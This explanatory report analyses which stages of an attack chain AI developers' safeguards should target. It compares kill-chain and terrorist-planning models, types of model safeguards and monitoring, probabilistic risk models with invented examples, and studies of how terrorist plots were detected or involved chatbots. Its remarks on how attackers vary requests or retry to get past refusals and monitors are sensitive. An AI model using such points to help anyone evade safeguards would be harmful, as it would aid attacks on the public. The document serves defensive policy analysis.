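# Which stage of an attack AI safeguards should target

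## What is an attack chain, and where can an AI safeguard act on it?

An attack chain is the series of stages an attacker must complete to cause harm. A bomber has to choose a target, obtain materials, prepare and carry out the attack, and stay unnoticed long enough to finish. Breaking into a computer network or releasing a pathogen involves a similar series of stages. Military planners and network defenders listed these stages long before chatbots existed, because a defender who knows them can choose where to intervene.

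AI developers also have to decide at which stages of an attack to intervene. A model may be asked about a building, a purchase, a timetable or a way of avoiding notice, and most people who ask such things have an ordinary reason. Blocking all of these questions would make the product nearly useless, while blocking none would leave a few dangerous users with a capable assistant. The developer might therefore have the model refuse at some stages, and at others only monitor use or limit the capability to people it has checked. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

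Four stages are enough to compare very different attacks. Target selection means choosing whom or what to harm. Acquisition means getting materials, tools or access. Logistics means preparing and carrying out the attack. Evasion means avoiding detection, which can happen throughout the other three stages. These four stages simplify more detailed models from three fields.

### Four models of the chain

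The phrase "kill chain" comes from US military targeting doctrine, which divides an engagement into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011) applied the idea to the people attacking their employer, the defence company Lockheed Martin. Their seven stages are reconnaissance (researching and choosing targets), weaponization (building the malicious file), delivery, exploitation (getting the intruder's code to run), installation (securing lasting access), command and control (opening a channel back to the intruder) and actions on objectives, which typically means copying data out.

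Hutchins and colleagues wrote for defenders whose opponents are well funded and come back for years. Ordinary incident response began after a break-in had succeeded, and they wanted defenders to act earlier and at more points. They argued that an intruder must get through every stage, so "just one mitigation disrupts the chain and the adversary". Their worked example covers three intrusion attempts in March 2009. The third relied on a software flaw that neither the vendor nor the defenders knew about, but the defenders recognised parts reused from the earlier attempts and stopped the attack at delivery. This single case, chosen by the people who ran the defence, doesn't show how often the method works, but it does show that defenders can stop an attack that uses a new capability at one stage by recognising the attacker's old habits at another.

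MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, started a more detailed catalogue called ATT&CK in 2013. It was first meant to help defenders detect intruders who were already inside a network, according to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*. ATT&CK groups hostile behaviour under "tactics", which are goals an intruder may have at some point. Unlike the stages of the kill chain, the tactics have no fixed order, and an intrusion need not include them all. The current version, described in MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October, has 15 tactics for business networks and 227 techniques under them. It adds entries on techniques that involve AI and on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

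The terrorist planning cycle comes from a general guide to how terrorists think and operate, produced by the US Army's Training and Doctrine Command in 2007. It has seven phases: broad target selection, intelligence and surveillance, specific target selection, pre-attack surveillance and planning, rehearsal, actions on the objective, and escape and exploitation (here "exploitation" means publicity). Ashton Hayes, writing in The Guardian (2008), a US military magazine on antiterrorism, used the cycle to advise base commanders, who usually have no warning that anyone is planning an attack. Hayes identified two phases in which a commander can still deter an attack, both while the plotters are watching the base. The group known as the Fort Dix Six looked over Dover Air Force Base and rejected it because its security was too tight. Hayes counts that as a victory, though the group still plotted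 against Fort Dix. Hayes also grants that no commander can enforce every possible check at the gate, because it would be too expensive and too inconvenient for people on the base. An AI developer has much the same difficulty with its users.

The biological chain comes from an experiment in OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), which divides the process into ideation, acquisition, magnification (producing a larger quantity), formulation (putting the product into a usable form) and release. Specialists at the consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote one research task for each stage. A hundred participants, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students, attempted all five tasks, some with only the internet and others also with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Dividing the process into stages let graders mark each answer against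 a fixed standard and let OpenAI compare how much the model helped at each stage. But the tasks tested only what people could find out and write down, and a good written answer about magnification doesn't show that the person could carry it out.

### How the models fit the four stages

The table places each model's stages under the four used here. For ATT&CK it gives only a selection of tactics.

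| Stage | Cyber kill chain | ATT&CK | Terrorist planning cycle | Biological chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target selection | Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance | Broad target selection; intelligence and surveillance; specific target selection | Ideation |
| Acquisition | Weaponization; delivery; exploitation | Resource Development; Initial Access | No separate phase | Acquisition |
| Logistics | Installation; command and control; actions on objectives | Execution; Persistence; Privilege Escalation | Pre-attack surveillance and planning; rehearsal; actions on the objective | Magnification; formulation; release |
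| Evasion | No separate stage | Stealth; Defense Impairment | Escape | No separate stage |

The fit is rough in several places. Delivery and exploitation are placed under acquisition because they give the intruder access, but the attack itself also begins with them, so they could reasonably be moved to logistics. Ideation is at least as much about choosing a weapon as choosing a victim. The seven-step biological chain in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) starts with the intention to attack, moves on to the idea for a particular agent, and includes the target population only at the end.

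The Army's cycle has no phase for obtaining weapons. Plotters choose a type of weapon during pre-attack planning, and the next phase is rehearsal. Four of the seven phases concern choosing and observing a target. That emphasis suited Hayes's purpose, since a base commander may notice people watching the fence but is unlikely to see what they buy. It suits an AI developer less well, because a user may ask a model about a purchase as easily as about a building. Five of the kill chain's seven stages cover events on the victim's own network, which an AI developer usually cannot see. AI developers therefore have reason to be cautious about adopting either model whole for their safeguards.

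### Where the picture of a chain misleads

In real attacks, one stage is not always finished before the next begins. *Defining the Terrorist Attack Cycle* (2012), from the private intelligence firm Stratfor, lists six stages where the Army lists seven, and puts surveillance in both target selection and planning. Plotters may return to choosing a target after they have begun to prepare, for example if the first proves too well guarded. Attacks also vary widely in how long they take. *The Attack Cycle Remains Relevant*, from the security consultancy TorchStone Global, contrasts the attacks of September 11, 2001, which took years, with simple attacks such as the 2019 stabbings at Fishmongers' Hall in London, which an attacker may complete in days or hours. In a simple attack, the early stages may be so short that a safeguard has almost nothing to act on.

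Stages also run in parallel. The ATT&CK definition of Resource Development, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA reproduces, covers resources that an intruder creates, buys or steals to support other phases, such as gaining access and avoiding defences. An intruder can keep acquiring these resources throughout the operation. Attackers can also skip stages. Qureshi and colleagues observe that new technology may make a step easier or let an attacker bypass it. If the attacker bypasses the step, a safeguard there offers no protection.

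Evasion fits least well into a chain of separate stages. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April record that MITRE split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic into two, Stealth and Defense Impairment. Stealth, as MITRE defines it, means hiding one's actions so that they look like normal behaviour, and Defense Impairment means breaking the security mechanisms themselves. MITRE has kept the older category for mobile devices, and under its definition, which the security firm Glexia reprints, evasion may be "a set of attributes the adversary applies to all other phases". That seems right for physical attacks as well. Someone who buys materials without attracting attention is acquiring and evading at once, so a question about how to do it could go under either heading.

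The chain is still useful, but these points weaken the claim that one break is enough. A block ends one attempt, provided the attacker cannot get around it, but the intruders Hutchins and colleagues studied tried repeatedly. How much a block lowers the attacker's overall chance of success depends on the probabilities at the other stages and on what the attacker does next.

### What each kind of safeguard can act on

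An AI developer can see only what users type and what the model does in reply, and some safeguards use more of this information than others. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, has sorted safeguards against biological misuse by function, and most of its categories also apply to other attacks.

Some safeguards are applied before anyone uses the model. A developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data or try to remove the knowledge from a finished model. Both methods withhold the same knowledge from a vaccine researcher and an attacker, regardless of the conversation. The Frontier Model Forum also cautions that a model may infer some of the missing knowledge from what remains.

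Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. This safeguard can use more information, because the model sees both the request and the earlier conversation. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model gave safer responses than its predecessor in serious cases where the wider context, rather than an explicit request, revealed the danger. The model also refused fewer harmless requests. These are the company's own tests, but they suggest that a model can use context beyond the current message to judge whether a request is harmful.

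A classifier is a separate program that scores requests or answers and can block or flag them. The less context it has, the harder it is to determine the stage of an attack, or whether there is an attack at all. The Forum says automated filters can miss a harmful purpose when each message looks innocent, and can block legitimate scientific questions at a high rate.

Account monitoring covers a longer period. The developer looks for patterns across a user's activity, such as repeated attempts to get sensitive information. *Risky Business*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes how OpenAI does this for biology. Automated systems and human experts watch for violations, and the company can suspend accounts or, in extreme cases, contact the police. Monitoring suits an attack chain better than the other safeguards do, because questions about a building, a purchase and a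 timetable reveal more together than separately. It is also the most intrusive safeguard, and the Forum admits that developers struggle to define a suspicious pattern without invading privacy or flagging ordinary research. The developer also sees only part of the chain if a user asks the model just one of those questions and takes the rest to a search engine.

Restricted access depends on who the user is. Under trusted access, a developer gives wider permissions to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that Astra's most advanced cybersecurity capabilities would go first to a group of testers, with a programme for defensive users to follow. These checks let a developer keep a dangerous capability available without offering it to everyone, but they make access less convenient and may exclude legitimate users who want to stay anonymous.

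Other organisations guard parts of the chain outside the model. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders and customers at the acquisition stage. The Forum regards this as a critical chokepoint because a digital design must pass through it to become physical material. An AI developer can support this safeguard but does not control it.

Developers combine these measures. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, for example, sets out plans to combine training on sensitive biological requests with detection, monitoring and enforcement. The Forum argues for layers because every safeguard is imperfect, and several together do better if they fail independently. Refusal training and a classifier may well make the same mistake when both rely on the same message, while an account monitor uses other evidence. The Forum also raises the possibility that outright refusals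 lead attackers to vary their approach, which makes misuse harder to detect. If so, monitoring may sometimes work better than refusing.

### Uplift, bottlenecks and the cost of a refusal

Comparing stages requires knowing how much AI helps an attacker at each one. This help is called uplift, meaning the improvement in an attacker's chance of success or speed beyond what other tools already allow. OpenAI gave the control group in its 2024 experiment full use of the internet, because an alarming answer from a model is no evidence of uplift if the user could have found the same thing with a search engine.

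A bottleneck is a stage where attackers often fail or need a lot of time, money or skill. A model may not provide the most uplift at the bottlenecks. For example, it might save an attacker hours of scheduling, which few people find hard, but help little with a laboratory skill that most people who try it can't master. A safeguard can prevent the most harm at stages that attackers could complete only with the model's help.

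Safeguards also affect legitimate users. Much of the relevant knowledge is dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful ends. Knowledge of pathogens, for example, can help someone develop a vaccine or make a pathogen more dangerous. Any block on dual-use questions will therefore cause some over-refusal, which is the refusal of legitimate requests. How much depends heavily on which stage of the attack the block targets. Few people outside a small number of professions need help formulating a biological agent, but a rule against questions about public buildings or delivery times would turn away an enormous number of people to inconvenience a handful of attackers, who could probably find the answers elsewhere.

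## How much does blocking one stage lower the chance of a successful attack?

Engineers estimate the chance of a rare disaster by splitting it into smaller events, estimating the probability of each and combining them. A 1975 study of nuclear reactors was the first to do this on a large scale for a complex system, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026). Several research groups now use the same method to estimate the risk of AI-assisted attacks.

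### The product formula

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate the harm to expect from one kind of attack in a year as follows:

expected harm = attempts × probability of success × harm per success

Murray and colleagues split the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes, because AI might draw in new attackers or let existing ones work faster. Harm can be measured in any unit. They use dollars for cyberattacks, while *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses casualties for biological attacks.

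An attack succeeds only if the attacker passes every necessary stage. By the chain rule of probability, the chance of success is exactly the product of the chances of passing each stage, given that the attacker has passed the earlier ones. This product shrinks quickly as the number of stages grows. Anterola and colleagues give an illustrative chain of eight phases for criminals who take over a company's network, using values from Barrett, Murray and colleagues' *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). Each phase has a probability of at least 0.5, but the product is about 0.08.

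Most of the numbers come from expert judgement. In Murray and colleagues' method, analysts choose an attacker, a target and a type of attack, break the attack into steps, and use past incidents to estimate each step's probability without AI. Then they show experts a benchmark task and ask what the probability would be if that were the hardest task the attacker's AI model could solve. The experts answer alone, discuss their answers and answer again, with a range as well as a best guess. A computer repeatedly draws values from these ranges and combines them to produce a spread of possible totals. A single scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work. Barrett and colleagues had nine cybersecurity experts estimate the uplift for one scenario and used language models to produce estimates at scale.

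### A worked example

The table uses invented probabilities for an attack with four abstract stages, A to D. The uplift factor is the probability of completing a stage with AI divided by the probability without it. The last two columns show the effect of a perfect safeguard at that stage alone, so that AI provides no help there.

| Stage | Without AI | With AI | Uplift factor | Chance of success with this stage guarded | Cut in risk |
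|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.96 | 1.2 | 0.0096 | 17% |
| B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.00576 | 50% |
| C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.01152 | 0% |
| D | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.0096 | 17% |
| Whole chain | 0.004 | 0.01152 | 2.88 | | |

AI raises the number of attempts that succeed from 4 in 1,000 to between 11 and 12, because the four uplift factors multiply to 2.88.

A safeguard at B halves the risk of a successful attack. One at A or D cuts it by 17%, and guarding both A and D cuts it by 31%, still much less than guarding B alone. A safeguard at C, by far the hardest stage, doesn't reduce the risk, because AI doesn't help anyone pass that stage. In general, removing the uplift at a stage cuts the total risk by 1 − 1/u, where u is that stage's uplift factor, regardless of how hard the stage is.

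Real safeguards don't block every request. If the safeguard at B blocked help for only half of the attackers who wanted it there, the average probability of success at B would be 0.3, and the overall chance of a successful attack would fall by a quarter.

Even perfect model safeguards at all four stages would leave the success rate at 0.004, because they can remove only the help the model adds. Other defenders don't face this limit. If C is the stage at which an attacker must order synthetic DNA, a supplier that screened orders well enough to halve the probability of success at C would also halve the total. The hardest stage may therefore be a good target for other defenders even if it is a poor one for AI developers.

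### Does the hardest stage need the most protection?

Murray and colleagues suggest using risk models to find the bottlenecks in an attack and setting defensive priorities based on them. The formula alone doesn't justify prioritizing bottlenecks, because halving any stage's probability halves the product, whether the stage starts at 0.96 or 0.05.

A refusal usually stops some share of the people who ask, so it lowers a stage's probability by a proportion, and the same proportional cut lowers the total equally at any stage, including the bottleneck. The advice to target the bottleneck would look better if safeguards took away percentage points instead. Lowering C by one point, from 0.05 to 0.04, would cut the total by a fifth, while lowering A by one point would cut it by about 1%.

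A better reason to care about the hardest stage is that AI could help attackers more there. Attackers already pass A 80% of the time without AI, so no model could multiply their chances at A by more than 1.25. They pass C only 5% of the time, so a model could multiply their chances there by as much as 20. If a later model raised that rate to 25%, a safeguard at C would cut the total chance of a successful attack by 80%, and C would become the best stage to guard. For similar reasons, Murray and colleagues' cyber work doesn't estimate uplift for steps that attackers already pass more than 85% of the time. A developer has good reason to keep testing its models on the hardest stages, even while its safeguards are elsewhere.

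Anterola and colleagues give an example in which uplift is largest at stages that are not bottlenecks. Barrett and colleagues found the largest uplift in cyberattacks at initial access and execution, but in tests on a simulated network, the bottlenecks came later in the chain.

For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues want a threshold that triggers stricter safeguards only if uplift is concentrated at the bottlenecks, which they identify as acquisition, formulation and delivery. They argue that uplift at the stages that depend mainly on information leaves the overall chance of success unchanged. This seems to conflict with their own formula, in which doubling any stage's probability doubles the total. They would be right if attackers already passed the information stages almost every time, since AI could then add little. They are also nearly right in absolute terms, because doubling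 a chance of one in a million makes it only two in a million. But even that increase might be worth preventing if the harm is as great as a pandemic.

### When attackers have more than one route

The example so far gives the attacker only one way through each stage. Suppose instead that B has two independent routes, each with a 0.4 probability of success, and that an attacker can try both. Both routes fail with a probability of 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, so the chance of passing B is 0.64. A safeguard that returns one route to 0.2 lowers the chance of passing B to 0.52, which cuts the chance of a successful attack by 19% instead of half. Guarding both routes would lower the chance of passing B to 0.36 and cut the chance of a successful attack by 44%.

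Murray and colleagues separately consider an attacker who has to commit to one route, for example because trying a second would risk exposure. If the attacker knows which route the developer has guarded and takes the other, the safeguard achieves nothing. If the attacker chooses without knowing, the average chance of passing B falls from 0.4 to 0.3, which cuts the overall chance of a successful attack by a quarter. Keeping a safeguard's coverage secret may therefore have some value, at least until attackers have had time to probe it.

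Routes that separate at one stage often rejoin at the next, so analysts can easily count the shared stages twice. Each of the two routes through B gives a complete chain about a 1.2% chance of success. Treating the two chains as independent gives a combined chance of 2.3%, but the correct figure is 1.8% because both chains need the same success at A, C and D. Murray and colleagues avoid this mistake by calculating shared stages once. A safeguard at a shared stage also covers every route, so guarding A cuts the total by 17% however many routes there are through B. That is almost as much as guarding one of B's two routes.

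Biological attacks are harder to assess because an attacker who is blocked on one route may be able to use another. Anterola and colleagues treat acquisition and delivery as stages with several possible routes, and warn that assigning either stage a single small probability would understate the attacker's chances. They concede that judging how far one route can replace another depends on expert opinion, and that experts disagree. A developer therefore can't tell from the chain of stages alone whether guarding one acquisition route would come closer to halving the risk or to leaving it unchanged.

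### Skill, retries and the number of attempts

People who are good at one stage of an attack are often good at the next. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and pass each of two stages 90% of the time, while the other half pass each stage only 10% of the time. Then 41% of attackers pass both stages, because most of those who pass the first are skilled and usually pass the second too. Multiplying the average pass rates for the two stages, which are both 50%, would give only 25%.

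Guarding a stage lowers risk much more when the people AI helps there can also finish the rest of the attack. If AI lifts the unskilled attackers to 90% at the first stage only, the average success rate at that stage rises from 50% to 90%, an uplift factor of 1.8. By the rule in the worked example, a safeguard that removes this uplift would cut the risk by 44%. But nine in ten of the unskilled attackers who pass the first stage fail at the second, so overall success rises only from 41% to 45%, and removing the uplift cuts it by just 9%. If AI instead lifts the unskilled attackers to 90% at both stages, overall success reaches 81%, and removing the uplift at either stage brings it down to 45%, a cut of 44%.

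Risk models differ in how well they account for dependence between stages. Anterola and colleagues would estimate separate stage probabilities for each level of attacker in their biological model, but they neglect the link between stages in their cyber model. Murray and colleagues can include skill as a common cause of success at several steps, although they don't connect every factor with every other. Accounting for dependence gets harder as a model gains parameters. Jackson and colleagues point out that five parameters have ten possible pairwise correlations and ten parameters have forty-five. They report that most current risk models assume independence and that modellers can rarely justify the assumption.

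Easy retries also weaken a safeguard. An attacker who can make five independent tries at B passes it 92% of the time with AI and 67% without, so removing the uplift cuts the total by 27% instead of half. Retries can even remove a bottleneck, since twenty independent tries at C turn a 5% chance into a 64% chance. These figures hold only if failures do little to set the attacker back and nobody notices them, which is more plausible for someone testing software in private than for someone who has to approach a guarded building.

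Repeated attacks by different people also matter, especially if one success would be a catastrophe. With 100 attempts at the chain in the table, guarding B halves the expected number of successes but lowers the chance of at least one success by less, from 69% to 44%.

AI may also increase the number of attempts. If attempts rose from 1,000 to 1,500 a year and AI improved the success rates of the stages as in the table, the expected number of successful attacks would rise from 4 to 17. Guarding stage B would lower it to 9, still more than double the original 4. Even if safeguards removed the uplift at all four stages, the expected number would be 6 because of the extra attempts.

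Anterola and colleagues estimate this effect for cyberattacks. In one category, extortion and network takeovers at large companies, they start from 50,000 attempts a year, half of which succeed and cause $4 million in harm each, for a baseline of $100 billion. They then assume that public access to a highly capable AI model adds 10% more attempts, 60% of which succeed, causing an extra $12 billion in harm. This figure counts only the added attempts. If the existing attackers also used the model and succeeded 60% of the time, the extra harm would total $32 billion.

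They chose these inputs themselves to illustrate the method, and adjusted the baseline figures so that the categories add up to an outside estimate of $500 billion a year. About 73% of the added harm in their calculation comes from high-volume attacks by less skilled people, but they describe this as a result of their modelling choices, not a finding. They also leave out any help that AI gives defenders. The dollar amounts therefore deserve little weight. The calculation is still a useful warning that much of the harm could come from additional ordinary attacks, which a safeguard at one difficult stage might barely affect. Restricting who can use a model, by contrast, can reduce the number of AI-assisted attempts and remove help at every stage at once.

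### Many weak attackers and a few strong ones

A developer also needs to know which attackers blocking a stage hinders. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, asked whether actors with few resources or those with many pose the greater biological threat. They assumed that resources follow a power law, so weak actors vastly outnumber powerful ones. They also assumed that an actor's chance of passing each step rises with resources along an S-shaped curve, staying low for weak actors before climbing steeply and levelling off for powerful ones. Under these assumptions, if an attack happens, a powerful actor is probably responsible, but weak actors quickly become the more likely source as the number of necessary steps falls.

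In a hypothetical example, 1,000 weak actors each have a 30% chance of passing each step of an attack, and 10 strong actors each have a 90% chance. If the attack has five steps, the weak actors together can expect 2.4 successes and the strong actors 5.9. If it has four, the weak actors can expect 8.1 and the strong actors 6.6. Removing one step more than triples the weak actors' expected successes but raises the strong actors' by only about 11%. A safeguard that keeps one step difficult for novices could therefore prevent many attacks when there are few steps, but it would do little to stop a well-funded group that doesn't need AI's help.

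Qureshi and colleagues use this result to argue that AI tools can raise the risk without taking over the whole process, since making several steps easier effectively shortens the chain. This is reasonable if the tools make those steps nearly certain to succeed. Raising a step's chance of success from 30% to 40% makes it easier but doesn't effectively remove it from the chain.

Sandberg and Nelson found that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on what an actor can do. In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, Montague (2023) argues that finding out how a new biological agent would spread outside the laboratory is at least tens of thousands of times harder than the steps before it, and that neither AI nor biotechnology removes the difficulty. If so, only highly resourced actors could cause a global catastrophe with a new agent. He concludes that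 governments should look for large secret programmes instead of trying to control access for large numbers of people.

Montague says this corrects Sandberg and Nelson, who he says found that weak actors as a class pose most of the danger. In their own summary, they report that result only for chains with few steps, so the two papers disagree less than he suggests. His estimate of the difficulty is based on theoretical argument and concerns new agents that spread by themselves across large areas. Even if he is right about those agents, weaker actors could still carry out smaller attacks, and safeguards against novices could prevent some of them.

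### Can anyone check the stage probabilities?

For biological attacks, nobody can check the product of the stage estimates against real outcomes, an objection Anterola and colleagues raise to their own approach. Experts can refine their guesses about each stage, but the number of sophisticated biological attacks attempted in the modern era is effectively zero, nobody has observed a complete chain succeed, and the casualties are hypothetical. Cyber analysts, by contrast, can correct a bad estimate using breach reports and tests on simulated networks.

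Murray and colleagues observe that the absence of attacks sets an upper bound on the risk. But a developer can't tell from this absence whether few people try or whether those who try fail. A stage safeguard does much more good in the second case.

Even the cyber estimates are uncertain. Anterola and colleagues estimated the success rate for taking over a company network in two ways. They got 0.084 by multiplying the phase estimates and 0.6 from an AI model's results on a simulated network. They regard these as estimates of the same quantity and leave the sevenfold gap as an open question. Murray and colleagues tried a different check. They secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert for review, and the expert objected to all three. This is reassuring, but it involved only one reviewer, and experts can agree on a number and still be wrong. Murray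 and colleagues hope to try a harder test, in which they would publish predictions before an uplift experiment and compare them with what the participants achieve.

In reply to the objection, Anterola and colleagues argue that the structure is useful even without reliable numbers, because it shows what to measure next. For biology, they conclude that the missing evidence is on uplift at acquisition, formulation and delivery. Jackson and colleagues also think a risk model is worth building before anyone puts numbers in it, since the work exposes hidden assumptions and gaps in the evidence.

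The reply is mostly convincing for the choice between stages. If C in the worked example were ten times harder, the chance of success would be ten times lower, but a safeguard at B would still halve it and one at A would still cut it by 17%. A developer can rank safeguards using the uplift factors alone, and researchers can estimate those factors with controlled experiments like OpenAI's in 2024. Jackson and colleagues expect such experiments to become more important because attacks carried out without AI will become harder to find for comparison.

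The ranking still depends on whether the analysts modeled the attack correctly. If acquisition has three good routes but the model includes only one, or if the volunteers AI helps most would fail at the next stage, even a precise uplift factor will lead to the wrong choice of safeguard. Researchers also don't yet know how to test some stages. Anterola and colleagues found no accepted way to measure AI's help with formulation or delivery, and it is hard to see how anyone could safely run a realistic delivery experiment.

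## At which stages are terrorist plots stopped, and where have attackers used chatbots?

Bombings and shootings are much better documented than biological attacks. Police have stopped dozens of plots and missed others, and researchers have used court files and news reports to study how plots were discovered. Few of these studies sort plots by stage, so matching their findings to target selection, acquisition, logistics and evasion takes some interpretation.

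### What gives a plot away

*Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2011) covers 86 plots against American targets from 1999 to 2009, all intended to cause casualties or catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure. Attackers carried out 18, and the authorities foiled the other 68. For each foiled plot, the study identifies the first clue that reached the police or an intelligence agency.

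| First clue | Foiled plots |
|---|---|
| Report of a specific plot | 29 |
| Link to known suspects or to earlier terrorist activity | 17 |
| Investigation of another crime | 12 |
| Report of suspicious behaviour | 10 |

The 29 reports include 12 tips from the public and 12 cases in which a plotter unknowingly approached an informant or undercover agent. Internet monitoring uncovered only three plots, though the researchers relied on public sources and may have missed others.

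Although the US Army emphasizes target selection, a report of possible surveillance was the first clue to only one of the 68 plots. At the acquisition stage, a stockpile of weapons or materials was never the first clue. Police often found stockpiles later, when they had another reason to search, and Strom and colleagues do not settle why nobody reported them earlier. Acquisition did expose plotters when it brought them into contact with other people. Some asked an informant for help getting explosives, and six plots came to light because police were investigating crimes such as robbery or counterfeiting.

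Dahl (2011) reached a similar conclusion about unsuccessful attacks on the United States in *The Plots that Failed*. Most plots fail because the authorities get precise information about a particular group's plan, usually through domestic police and security work, and seldom because an analyst links faint signals. This gives AI developers some reason to doubt that they can find attackers by looking for patterns across innocent-looking questions. But they have one advantage over Dahl's analysts, because a user may describe the plan to the model outright.

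Terrorists usually do something noticeable before an attack. Smith, Damphousse and Roberts studied American cases from 1980 to 2002 in *Pre-Incident Indicators of Terrorist Incidents* (2006) and found about two and a half known preparatory acts per incident. On average, planning for a specific attack began two to three months beforehand. In *A Look at Terrorist Behavior*, Smith reports that the most common preparations were surveillance, robbery and theft to raise money, weapons offences and bomb-making, which cover target selection, acquisition and logistics. Planning time varied widely. Ten attacks by international groups took an average of 92 days to plan, while those by environmental extremists took 14. One environmental group did 85% of its known preparation in the last six days, so a developer that took a week to review a flagged account would have been too late to see most of it.

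Smith's figures come from acts that investigators reconstructed afterwards. They show the stages at which police had a chance to notice a plot, which may be quite different from the stages at which plots fail.

### How often lone attackers reveal their plans

Lone attackers have no accomplices who might inform the police, but most tell somebody. *Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) examined 119 people who carried out or planned attacks alone. In 64% of cases, family or friends knew that the person specifically intended to engage in terrorism, and in 58% other people knew details of the preparations. *An exploratory analysis of leakage warning behavior in lone-actor terrorists* (Rose and Morrison, 2021) reports these percentages. Researchers use "leakage" to mean revealing, deliberately or not, the motive or means for an attack.

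*Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation* (Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues, 2018) looked at 55 cases in more detail. It found that 86% of the lone actors had told others about their extremist convictions, but only 26% had revealed a specific intention, such as killing a particular person. Stricter definitions probably explain much of the gap between this 26% and the earlier 64%. The second study only weakly confirms the first, because 43 of its 55 cases came from the first.

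Only 26% of the 55 took steps to keep the plot secret, and 24% tried to hide weapons or materials. Leakage usually began months or years before the attack, and before most of the practical preparation. Someone who notices it may therefore have time to act while the attacker is still choosing a target or looking for a weapon.

Attackers who reveal their plans have tended to do so in person. *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings*, a study of 170 American shooters from 1966 to 2019, found that 79 had communicated their intent, 52 of them face to face and only ten online. Many of those shootings took place before most people were online, but Rose and Morrison found something similar in 31 recent American cases inspired by the Islamic State. The people involved expressed general support for violence in writing and online, but tended to share their intentions and the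 details only in conversation with people they took to be sympathisers. A developer that waits for users to declare their intentions may therefore miss many attackers. Still, someone who wants a chatbot's help may have to disclose part of the plan to get a useful answer.

Some attackers reveal almost nothing about their plans. The man who attacked the Tree of Life synagogue in Pittsburgh in 2018 had posted hateful messages for a long time, but *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack* identifies only his last post, about a minute before he began, as a disclosure of intent. Schuurman and colleagues warn that the few who keep their plans well hidden are among the most dangerous.

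### Were they caught, or did they fail?

An attack may fail because someone noticed it or because the attacker lacked the skill to finish it. AI developers need to know which, since a model can supply some of the missing skill but can't easily keep a talkative attacker from revealing the plot.

Strom and colleagues counted a plot as carried out if the attacker went through with it, even if nothing exploded. The 18 who "succeeded" therefore include the man whose bomb failed to bring down an airliner on Christmas Day 2009. The 68 foiled plots were stopped by detection, and the study doesn't count technical failures separately. Schuurman and colleagues do. In their sample, 74% carried out an attack, including the 13% of cases that failed during the attempt. The other 26% were arrested before they could try, so detection stopped at least twice as many as incompetence did.

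But few of the 55 had much skill. Only 15% had any military or paramilitary background, and about a third had practised shooting, although information on practice was missing for another third. Schuurman and colleagues suggest that this may explain why lone attackers kill fewer people than groups do. If so, better help at the logistics stage might mainly make attacks deadlier, with little change in how many people manage to attack.

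Lack of skill can also lead to detection. A plotter who can't obtain or build something has to ask for help, and in 12 of the 68 foiled plots the person asked was working with the authorities. Strom and colleagues found that nearly 30% of lone plotters reached the point of attack, compared with 16% of groups, which fits the idea that involving other people is risky. A chatbot that answered the same questions might both supply the knowledge and remove the need to approach someone who might call the police. No study here has measured the second effect. If it is real, the developer receives the request that an informant would otherwise have heard, so what it does with the conversation matters as much as whether the model refuses.

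### The plots nobody hears about

All these studies leave out plots that never became public, such as those that plotters abandoned before anyone noticed or that intelligence agencies stopped in secret. Strom and colleagues acknowledge both gaps. Harvard's Belfer Center adds that intelligence successes attract less publicity than failures and that several widely used databases omit foiled attacks.

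The share of plots foiled depends heavily on which cases are counted. Strom and colleagues excluded more than 135 small attacks on property by animal rights and environmental groups, none of which the authorities had foiled. Including them would have lowered the share from 79% to below 31%. Excluding them was reasonable, because these attacks rarely aimed to hurt anyone and police gave them lower priority. But the familiar claim that the authorities stop four plots in five holds only for serious plots that came to light.

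No dataset includes people who try to get materials, fail and lose interest. This is the most troublesome omission for choosing between stages, because such people would be evidence that acquisition is a bottleneck. The finding that stockpiles never provide the first clue therefore doesn't show that barriers to acquisition are useless, because those barriers may stop people long before there is a stockpile to find. A model's refusals may also lead people to drop their plans without leaving a case to study.

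The samples probably exaggerate leakage too. Schuurman and colleagues picked the cases with the richest information, and attackers who talked a lot leave more information behind. *What Do Closed Source Data Tell Us About Lone Actor Terrorist Behavior?* used non-public data on lone attackers in Britain and found that the vast majority still showed signs of a grievance, growing intent, growing capability and attack planning beforehand. This makes it less likely that journalists invented the pattern, though the non-public data also leave out people who never came to the authorities' attention.

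### Attackers who consulted chatbots

The record for chatbots is much shorter. *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. In one of them, Montreal police arrested a teenager in August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack, and they allege that the teenager used AI in the "potential planning". ICCT also describes interviews in which members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram told Cambridge researchers that they use chatbots a lot, including at the logistics stage.

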